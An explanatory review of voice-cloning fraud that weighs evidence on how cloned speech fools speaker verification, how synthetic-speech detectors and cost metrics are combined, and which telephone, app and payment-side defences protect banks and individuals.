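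In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, researchers cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three systems and tested the clones on ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-verification model. At a threshold that let in only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, the model accepted 43% to 83% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker was between 0.56 and 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. A threshold high enough to stop most clones would therefore also reject many customers.

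The researchers trained this verifier themselves, so the percentages do not describe any bank's product, although the paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems. They also had 20 minutes of clean speech from each person, which a fraudster may not have.

### Joining a detector to the verifier

A bank can run a synthetic-speech detector before its speaker verifier, after it, or at the same time. The decisions are the same in all three designs, because a caller always has to pass both checks. Running one check first only saves computing power, because the second can be skipped when the first rejects the caller.

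Another approach is to add the two scores and apply a single threshold, but the scores need comparable scales. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, while many detectors' scores have no upper limit. Suppose a customer has a similarity of 0.7 and a detector score of 5, and a stranger speaking naturally has 0.1 and 9. The sums are 5.7 and 9.1, so the stranger looks like the better match. If the system first maps the detector scores to the range from 0 to 1, the sums become about 1.7 and 1.1.

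Jung, Tak and colleagues measured this effect with ECAPA-TDNN as the verifier and AASIST as the detector, counting ordinary impostors and spoofed speech as calls to reject. The verifier alone had an EER of 23.83%. Adding the raw detector scores lowered it only to 19.31%, but adding the squeezed scores lowered it to 1.71%. A small network that took both systems' embeddings as input had an EER of 6.54%.

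### Counting the cost of both systems' errors

A detector's own EER does not show how well the pair protects an account. If a detector misses a poor clone that the verifier then rejects, no harm follows. If it flags a customer, the customer cannot get in, however good the verifier is. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, therefore measure the average cost of the pair's wrong decisions. For a gate, their tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) is the sum of three terms:

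- Customers: share of calls × cost of rejecting a customer × [FPR + (1 − FPR) × m]
- Ordinary impostors: share of calls × cost of accepting an impostor × (1 − FPR) × i
- Clones: share of calls × cost of accepting a clone × FNR × s

FPR and FNR are again the detector's error rates. The verifier rejects a share m of customers and accepts a share i of ordinary impostors and a share s of cloned voices.

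In Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues' banking example, the penalty is 1 for rejecting a customer and 10 for accepting an impostor or a cloned voice. Of the calls that don't use clones, customers make 99% and ordinary impostors make 1%. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 calls use clones. The error rates that follow are invented. The verifier rejects 1% of customers, and accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 80% of clones. The detector flags 2% of genuine speech and misses 10% of clones.

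| Caller | Calls | Errors, verifier alone | Cost | Errors, with detector | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 9,801 | 98 rejected | 98 | 292 rejected | 292 |
| Ordinary impostor | 99 | 1 accepted | 10 | 1 accepted | 10 |
| Clone | 100 | 80 accepted | 800 | 8 accepted | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 908 | | 382 |

The detector cuts the total cost by more than half, although it triples the number of rejected customers. If only one call in 1,000 used a clone, the detector would raise the cost from about 190 to about 310. With these error rates, it lowers the cost only if at least about one call in 370 uses a clone. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues similarly found that a strong detector from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge barely reduced the cost when one call in 1,000 was spoofed.

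If accepting a clone were 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a customer, rather than ten times, the detector would be worth using as long as at least one call in about 37,000 used a clone.

The result also depends on how well the detector recognizes fakes from new generators. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems*, a detector combining XLS-R with AASIST had an EER of 0.83% on fakes from the generators it was trained on and 24.84% on fakes from eight newer ones. If both error rates in the example were 24.84%, the total cost would be about 2,700, three times the cost with no detector. A more lenient threshold would reduce this. The test on newer generators used just 326 clips, and many of the fakes came from generators available only as demonstrations, so differences in recording quality may have added to the error.

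The formula multiplies the two systems' error rates, which assumes that their errors are independent. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues assumed this mainly so that different teams could measure the two systems separately. If the clones that sound most like the customer also leave the fewest traces, more than eight of the 100 would get through.

A detector also performs worse when its threshold has to be chosen in advance. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues set the threshold on the 2019 development data, then tested on the evaluation data, which has different attacks. On a scale where 1 is no better than having no detector, one leading entry's error score was 0.33, compared with 0.04 at the best possible threshold. On simulated replay attacks, which varied less, it made almost no difference which data was used to set the threshold.

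### Combined systems in competition

In a 2022 challenge run by Jung, Tak and colleagues, the best of 23 entries had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.13%. That is lower than the EER of ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-verification model, when tested without spoofed speech. The organisers hoped this result would ease concerns about spoofing, but the challenge used the ASVspoof 2019 LA dataset, which is now easy for good detectors.

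Later challenges use the a-DCF, a version of the cost that works for any system with a single final score. *ASVspoof 5*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the general formula. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* lists the official settings, which keep the 5% share of spoofed speech from the detector ranking and apply its tenfold cost to every wrongly accepted caller. Customers make 94.05% of the calls and ordinary impostors 0.95%. With these values, the formula becomes

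a-DCF = 1.58 × share of customers rejected + 0.16 × share of impostors accepted + 0.84 × share of spoofed calls accepted.

A system that accepts everyone scores 1. As in the detector ranking, the results assume each system's best possible threshold.

Pretrained models helped here too. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports that one team's a-DCF on ASVspoof 5 was 0.281 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open one. The team credits both pretraining and a strong speaker verifier. Even in the open condition, the a-DCF ranged from 0.037 to 0.197 depending on the attack.

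The WildSpoof challenge of 2026 used rougher speech, taken from celebrity interviews. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, used a gate with an XLSR-based detector and three verifiers. Their final entry had an a-DCF of 0.046 on SpoofCeleb, which supplied the detector's training data, but 0.41 on ASVspoof 5 and 0.33 on the 2022 challenge's test. A system would score 0.41 if its only errors were accepting 49% of spoofed calls, or if its only errors were rejecting 26% of customers.

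Another entry, described in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), went from 0.052 on the dataset that teams used during the contest to 0.216 on the final one. Combining a detector with a verifier evidently doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar fakes.

General audio language models are not a ready alternative to conventional systems. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) found that the models performed near chance at verifying speakers and rejecting spoofed speech until they were trained specifically for it. After that training, some were competitive with conventional systems.

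### Journalists against working systems

Reporters have passed several institutions' voice checks with clones of their own voices:

- **Lloyds Bank, 2023.** Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, passed the bank's Voice ID check. He could then see his balance and a list of recent transactions and transfers, according to SC Media's *Security of voice verification ID systems put into question, again*.
- **Centrelink, 2023.** A Guardian journalist got into their own self-service account with AI-generated speech and a customer reference number, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*.
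- **Santander and Halifax, 2024.** A BBC reporter passed both banks' checks. BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* describes how Santander's automated line recognised the reporter's registered phone number before it asked for the voice.

These tests show that a clone could pass the voice check in systems that real customers used, but a few successes do not show how often it would. The reporters also had advantages that a stranger would lack. They could record as much of their own voice as they needed, they knew their own account details, and the BBC reporter had the right phone.

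*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that independent security auditors have also used synthetic speech to get past banks' working systems. None of this evidence measures how many fraudsters have done the same.

### Keep it or drop it?

After the Lloyds test, Rachel Tobac, chief executive of SocialProof Security, urged all organisations to replace voice authentication with a secure method such as multi-factor authentication. This requires at least two kinds of evidence, for example a password and a registered device. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) quotes her warning that an attacker could get into an account without dealing with the victim in person. Many people's voices are publicly available online, and a customer whose voice has been copied cannot change it as they could a password.

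Services Australia makes the opposite case in *Making it easier to call us*, describing voiceprints as quick and secure and saying they let callers complete several transactions without waiting for an officer. The alternatives have weaknesses too. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication* points out that when a system locks out a genuine customer, it usually falls back on PINs, security questions or an agent, the methods that voice checks were supposed to improve on. This fallback also weakens the voice check, because a fraudster who knows the answers can fail the voice check on purpose.

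The two sides partly have different attackers in mind. With the invented error rates above, the verifier accepts 99% of customers and 1% of ordinary impostors, so a match is 99 times as likely from a customer as from an impostor. A match is therefore strong evidence that the caller is not someone who has only bought stolen account details. But the verifier also accepts 80% of clones, so a match is only about 1.2 times as likely from a customer as from a clone. Adding the detector raises this ratio to about 12, which is useful but far too weak to be the only protection for a large transfer.

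Voice can therefore still add security alongside other checks, but not if it replaces them. The Australian Government Architecture website lists not needing a PIN or security questions as a benefit of Services Australia's voiceprint. Removing those checks also leaves fewer obstacles for a caller with a good voice clone.

The other signals that banks might combine with voice are also imperfect. Which?'s *Is it really your bank calling?* describes test calls that displayed forged numbers belonging to six banks, including HSBC, Lloyds and Santander. Phone companies can block calls that display numbers banks use only to receive calls, but they cannot do the same for customers' numbers, because customers need to call out. A displayed number is therefore weaker evidence than approval from a registered device. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that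 behaviour can be forged too, describing fraud that imitates a familiar customer's voice and an ordinary typing pace. A fraudster who has studied one victim may have the victim's voice, number and answers to security questions, so a bank cannot treat these as independent evidence.

The industry is mostly keeping voice and adding checks to it. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) describes new tools from Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop that look for fraud or automated callers throughout a conversation. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a $25 million funding round for Modulate and a forecast of almost 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028. These figures indicate demand for the products but don't measure how well they work.

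Jakimenko (2026) argues in the opinion article *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the European Union's AI Act should include rules on identity verification but does not. She criticizes only that law, and other rules on banking security may still limit what a bank can accept as proof of identity.

A bank could keep voice checks but use them only to add security. A mismatch would trigger an extra check, but callers whose voices matched would still have to pass all the usual ones. The bank would still catch many ordinary impostors, and a fraudster with a cloned voice would avoid only the extra check. But customers would lose much of the speed that made voice checks attractive.

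## What protects a person who gets a call from a cloned voice?

A bank can check a caller's password or registered device as well as their voice, but someone who answers a call from a relative or colleague usually has only the voice and the number on the screen to go by. A fraudster has to copy a voice, get a call through, keep the victim talking and collect the money, and defences exist at each step.

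### Copying the voice

Companies that sell voice cloning can demand proof that the speaker agreed to it. Four of the six products in the Consumer Reports assessment only required users to tick a box, but Arshad notes that the other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had made cloning without consent harder. Even a strict check stops only the fraudsters who use that company's product, because anyone can run a public generator such as F5-TTS on their own computer without a consent check.

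Watermarks have the same weakness. If a phone found a provider's watermark in a caller's voice, that would be strong evidence that the voice was synthetic, but not that the call was fraudulent, since businesses use synthetic voices too. A missing watermark is much weaker evidence that the voice is real. If half of all cloned calls came from services whose watermarks survived the phone line, finding no watermark would only halve the odds that a call used a clone. Fraudsters would also have a reason to switch to generators that don't add watermarks.

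It is also difficult for a watermark to survive a phone call. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent watermarking systems, all designed for clips of a second or more at 12,000 to 44,100 samples per second. An ordinary call carries 8,000 samples per second, so part of the sound that holds such a watermark may never reach the listener.

### Checking the number

In telephony, a "spoofed" call displays a false number, whatever the voice sounds like. The main technical defence in the United States is STIR/SHAKEN, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires for internet-based calls. The caller's phone company adds a digital signature to the data that sets up the call, with a grade of A, B or C for how confident the company is that the caller is allowed to use the number. The recipient's phone company then verifies the signature.

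Rabhi and colleagues point out that the system is not worldwide and that older parts of the phone network often lose the signature. According to figures they cite, a quarter of B-grade calls and a third of C-grade calls are robocalls, though not all robocalls are fraudulent. More basically, the signature applies to the number and not the speaker, so a fraudster calling from a properly registered number could get an A grade with any voice.

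Carriers have added their own checks. In July 2026, Bell Canada announced a tool that flags calls with false numbers (BNN Bloomberg, *Bell rolling out new tool to detect and flag spoofed phone calls*, 2026). It works automatically on any Android phone or iPhone (Telecompaper, *Bell launches AI-powered spoofed call detection service*).

In South Korea, the state internet agency KISA collects reports of unwanted calls and passes the worst numbers to carriers for blocking. It received about 1,300 reports in the first month after it linked its system to SK Telecom's call app (최, 2026, *SKT 에이닷 음성스팸 신고 '1300건'*). Carriers can block a number this way only after someone reports it, and fraudsters can change numbers. The carriers still face criticism for failing to block fraudulent calls effectively (Kim, 2026, *Why Can’t Telco Stop ‘010’ Voice Phishing Calls?*).

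In February 2024 the FCC ruled that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so robocalls that use one generally need the recipient's consent. Later that year it fined a man $6 million for displaying a false number on robocalls he was behind that imitated President Biden. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) notes that journalists and a subpoena, not a detector, identified the source of those calls. Such rules help against callers whom regulators can find, but they are unlikely to deter someone abroad who is already committing fraud.

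### Checking the caller's phone

Google's phone app has a check that goes beyond the number. Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026), in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, describe how it works when a call appears to come from a saved contact:

1. The contact's phone sends an encrypted confirmation over the internet while it places the call.
2. If no confirmation arrives, the recipient's phone asks the contact's phone whether it is making a call.
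3. If the contact's phone replies that it is not, the recipient gets a warning to hang up.

The check does not depend on the voice, so it works equally well against a perfect clone and a human mimic. But the contact and the person receiving the call both need Google's phone app on Android 12 or later, and Lynch and colleagues do not describe a warning for when the contact's phone is off. They also give no figures for how often the feature warns correctly. The feature would not have helped Deborah Del Mastro, whose supposed kidnapper called from an unknown number, or the chairman of Fideuram, whose first contact with the fraudsters was a WhatsApp message.

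CallShield, the system that Rabhi and colleagues designed, needs no internet connection because it sends its proof through the sound of the call. The two people first agree on a secret key, for example in person or when a customer registers with a bank. During a call, the software changes the speech very slightly every 40 milliseconds. Each change carries one bit (a 0 or a 1), so the software sends 25 bits per second.

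The recipient's phone sends a random challenge. The caller's phone combines the challenge with the secret key in a standard cryptographic function and returns the result. The recipient's phone does the same calculation, and the results match only if both phones hold the same key. Each call has a new challenge, so a response recorded from an earlier call won't pass the check.

The messages are short, but protecting them against transmission errors makes them much longer. The times below follow from the published message lengths, including a 15-bit pattern that marks the start of each message:

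| Message | Sent by | Bits after error protection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start signal | caller | 31 | 1.8 s |
| Challenge (128 bits) | recipient | 511 | 21.0 s |
| Response (128 bits) | caller | 511 | 21.0 s |
| Finish signal | recipient | 31 | 1.8 s |

These add up to about 46 seconds. With delays to keep the two phones aligned, the exchange took 54.8 seconds when every message arrived the first time, and about 63 seconds on average with two retries. A fraudster who needs only a passcode could get it in that time.

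On clean recordings, 86% of exchanges succeeded at the first attempt. The rate rose to 99.2% when the system could retry failed messages twice and strengthen the signal each time. It was at least 95% when noise, echo or filtering affected a fifth of the audio. No attacker without the key passed.

These tests were simulated on recorded phone conversations, and the distortions did not include speech codecs such as GSM. That is a serious gap, because CallShield hides its bits in the kind of detail that codecs discard. Many failures occurred where the audio was silent or had little high-frequency sound. The recipient's challenge must also be carried in the recipient's own audio, and a caller can order a frightened victim not to speak, as Del Mastro's caller did.

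A fraudster would not start the exchange, so the call would look like one from anybody who does not use CallShield. The missing proof is therefore suspicious only if the real person always provides it. A successful exchange confirms only that the caller's phone holds the key, and a thief could be using that phone.

### Listening for a synthetic voice

Once the conversation starts, software can look for signs of synthesis in the voice. Banerjee and colleagues designed SENTRY to do this inside a phone network on cheap hardware. It measures properties such as the energy in each frequency band, mostly with simple whole-number operations such as addition and comparison. A set of decision trees trained on real and fake speech then turns these measurements into a score. SENTRY does not use a pretrained speech model, because such models need far more computing power.

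SENTRY makes its decision in 220 nanoseconds, but that excludes the time another processor takes to compute the measurements. Most of the delay for a victim is the time needed to collect enough speech, which Banerjee and colleagues did not measure.

SENTRY was 98.75% accurate on WaveFake, a collection of fakes made with six vocoders. On the simulated telephone speech from ASVspoof 2019, it was 94.75% accurate, with an EER of 5.05%. Both tests used only generators that were in its training data. Tak and colleagues' XLS-R detector had an EER of 0.5% on speech that had been through the same type of codec, although most of the attack algorithms were not in its training data. The recordings were different, but SENTRY's EER was about ten times as high on a test that should have been easier.

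SENTRY has a second detector, meant for unfamiliar generators, which learns only what genuine speech looks like and flags anything unusual. On the telephone speech its EER was 43.2%, close to guessing, even though the generators were familiar to the rest of the system. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested it on unfamiliar generators.

Several companies already offer this kind of detection, or plan to:

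- **LG Uplus**, a South Korean carrier, added "Anti-DeepVoice" to its free call app, ixi-O, on 30 June 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Free AI Phishing Blocker"... LG Uplus Aims for 6 Million ixi-O Users*. It runs on the phone itself.
- **Honor** planned an update for its Magic8 Pro phone in late December 2025 that shows a warning during suspicious calls, as *HONOR Magic8 Pro To Get New AI Voice Cloning Detection Tool* describes.
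- **Ribbon Communications** has announced a service that works inside the network and would therefore cover any handset. Customers' laboratory trials should begin in early 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Ribbon brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection*.

LG Uplus has released the most detail about its detector. It needs about five seconds of speech, and the company trained it on about 3,000 hours from two million calls, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. That averages 5.4 seconds per call, so the company probably used short excerpts. It says the detector relies partly on abnormal high frequencies that people cannot perceive. But even a wideband call carries nothing above about 7,000 hertz, which is well within human hearing, so any evidence that reaches the phone must be in sound that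 people can hear, even if they do not notice it.

*Case Study Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025), published by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports 95% detection accuracy for LG Uplus's system, which judges both the voice and the words. Readers can't tell from this combined figure how well the app recognises synthetic voices or how often it interrupts genuine calls. The frequency of those interruptions matters most when cloned calls are rare.

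Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to trigger a second check, not to make high-stakes decisions on their own. For that to work, the user has to notice the warning. Someone holding a phone to their ear may not see a message on the screen, so it is sensible that ixi-O also plays a sound.

### Listening for a scam

Other systems check the conversation for signs of fraud, such as pressure to act quickly or a request for a passcode. These signs can appear whether the caller uses a cloned voice, a disguised voice or their own, so such systems cover far more fraud than voice detection does, including calls from strangers posing as bank staff.

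Google's Scam Detection warns users about speech patterns common in fraud. It was available on Pixel phones in 12 countries when Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced that it would come to Samsung phones. Android Authority's *First Pixel and Samsung, now another brand could get Google's Scam Detection* (2026) reports that the analysis runs on the phone and that code in Google's software suggests vivo phones may get it next. Edaily's *“말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다”…KT, AI 탐지 3.0 출시* (2026) reports that the South Korean carrier KT launched AI Detection 3.0 in November 2026, which considers the caller's manner and voice as well as the words.

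*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* gives detailed test results for StreamFraudNet, a research system that uses a frozen wav2vec 2.0 and works from sound without a transcript. The researchers trained it only on whole calls labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, so nobody had to mark where the fraud began. The system gives its first score after 10 seconds of speech and updates it every two seconds.

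The main test used 320 scripted English conversations, half of them scams. A text-to-speech system voiced all of them, so the detector could not identify scams by recognising synthetic speech. Its AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.953 after 10 seconds, 0.984 after 20 seconds and 0.996 after a minute.

Those results are probably too optimistic for real calls. A classifier that used only conversation length had an AUC of 0.859 when the researchers averaged the scores from three training runs, although single runs varied widely. Length cannot explain StreamFraudNet's result after 10 seconds, but the classifier's result shows that the scripted scams differed from the harmless conversations in ways unrelated to fraud.

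A version of StreamFraudNet trained for Mandarin was only 71.3% accurate on 7,021 Mandarin telephone conversations. Labelling every call as fraud would have been 52.7% accurate. A much larger audio language model, trained to reason about each call, reached 84.2%.

On a server, StreamFraudNet processed calls much faster than they played, but the researchers did not test it on a phone. They also could not measure how soon it warns of a scam, because the data do not mark when each scam begins. They advise against using its scores to block calls automatically.

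Content detection is probably weakest where fraud resembles ordinary business. A lawyer confirming a transfer may say much the same things whether or not the transfer is genuine. Genuine calls can also resemble fraud, since a bank's real fraud department talks about stolen money and urgent action.

Scam detection intrudes on privacy because the software has to analyse private conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Processing calls on the phone lowers the risk, but users have to trust the company's description of what stays there. After an incident in December 2025, LG Uplus acknowledged that some ixi-O features run through servers, but said that scam and fake-voice detection run on the phone, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus*. In August 2026 it began collecting original call audio from users who consent, partly to improve scam detection, according to 박 (2026), in *LG유플러스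 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집*. These recordings can help detectors learn from real calls, but a call also contains the other person's voice and words.

### Stopping the payment

One of the simplest defences is to hang up and call the person the caller claims to be, on a number the victim already has. This can work even if the victim doesn't recognise the voice as fake. Del Mastro did this only after she had paid. Calling back helps only if the victim chooses the number independently. In the Fideuram case, the call that confirmed the transfers came from the fraudsters.

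GSMA's *LG Uplus* reports that South Koreans lost 854.5 billion won to voice phishing in 2024 and 642.1 billion in the first half of 2025. It also reports that some of the criminals persuade victims to install malicious apps that intercept calls and redirect even emergency calls to the gang. Someone who has installed an app at a caller's request should therefore call back from a different phone.

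Kimberly Hyun, the marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, recommends that two people agree on a code word only they know. A fraudster who can imitate a daughter's voice perfectly still has to know the word. But the victim has to remember to ask for it, and the caller may make an excuse or forbid questions. A family could agree in advance to hang up and call back whenever a caller won't give the word.

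Companies can require two people to approve a large payment. This helps most if each person checks the request separately. If a caller has a 20% chance of deceiving each approver and the two check independently, the chance of deceiving both is 4%. If the second approver trusts the first, the chance stays at 20%. Requiring a second approval also adds no real check if the finance department treats the chairman's instruction as proof that the request is genuine.

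A delay before large or unusual payments gives people time to make these checks and gives a bank time to stop a transfer before the money moves through several accounts. Alerts to banks abroad helped Fideuram recover more than half of its money. These cases show how call-backs and delays can help, but they are not controlled tests, so they do not show how much fraud such measures prevent. Delays also hold up genuine payments, including some for real emergencies.

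The law can decide who bears the loss if these measures fail. Under British rules that took effect in October 2024, banks and other payment firms must generally reimburse people who are tricked into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's firms split the cost, which gives both a reason to question suspicious transfers. The rules do not cover international payments, so they would not have applied to transfers like those made by Del Mastro, who does not expect to get her money back. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects customers against electronic transfers they did not authorise, but generally not against those they were deceived into making themselves.

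### Did researchers prepare for the wrong harms?

Little of the evidence above comes from live calls. Raza argues that this reflects a wider mistake, in which deepfake researchers prepared for fake videos of politicians while most of the actual harm came from sexual images of private individuals, cloned voices in scam calls, and fakes shared in private messages. Raza considers this mismatch, rather than the ability of the models, the main obstacle to practical defence.

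To measure the mismatch, Raza sorted 438 deepfake papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71.0%) were about videos of public figures and 111 (28.5%) were about audio. Only one was about sexual images of private individuals, one was about private messaging, and none were about live detection. Raza adds that nearly all the audio papers tested detectors on finished recordings.

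Raza's count of papers is better evidence for the claim about live detection than for a claim that researchers neglected voices, since more than a quarter of the papers were about audio. The search found few papers from security conferences, where work on caller authentication might appear, and it left out 2026, when SENTRY, CallShield and StreamFraudNet appeared. Raza also counted 13 widely used test collections, three of which include audio. The three named are all audio-visual, so this count apparently omits ASVspoof, which has included telephone speech since 2021.

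The evidence of harm is weaker for voice fraud than for sexual images. Raza cites FBI reports for losses in the billions from fraud using synthetic media, and for rapid growth in complaints. But the FBI's 2025 total for losses in all AI-related complaints was $893 million, mostly from investment fraud, and its label for these complaints is too new to show growth. Actual losses may be far higher, but these data do not establish Raza's claim that voice cloning is the fastest-growing kind of deepfake harm by financial loss.

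Raza anticipates the objection that these scams depend on manipulating people, not on the technology. He replies that voice-clone scams did not exist at their current volume before consumer cloning tools, but that is almost true by definition. A better test would be how many of these frauds a human impostor could have carried out, which Raza does not estimate.

The argument about testing is much stronger. Raza calls for tests that use realistic phone lines, measure the delay before a decision and include the pressure of a real scam. SENTRY's tests didn't measure delay and CallShield's didn't include codecs, so both fall short of this. Better-targeted research could also improve the detectors, since training with suitable distortions has greatly reduced errors on telephone speech. But the models are still limited too, and many detectors fail on unfamiliar generators even with clean audio.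 Detection research also has to compete for anti-fraud funding with phone handshakes, call-backs and payment delays, which work however good the clone is.
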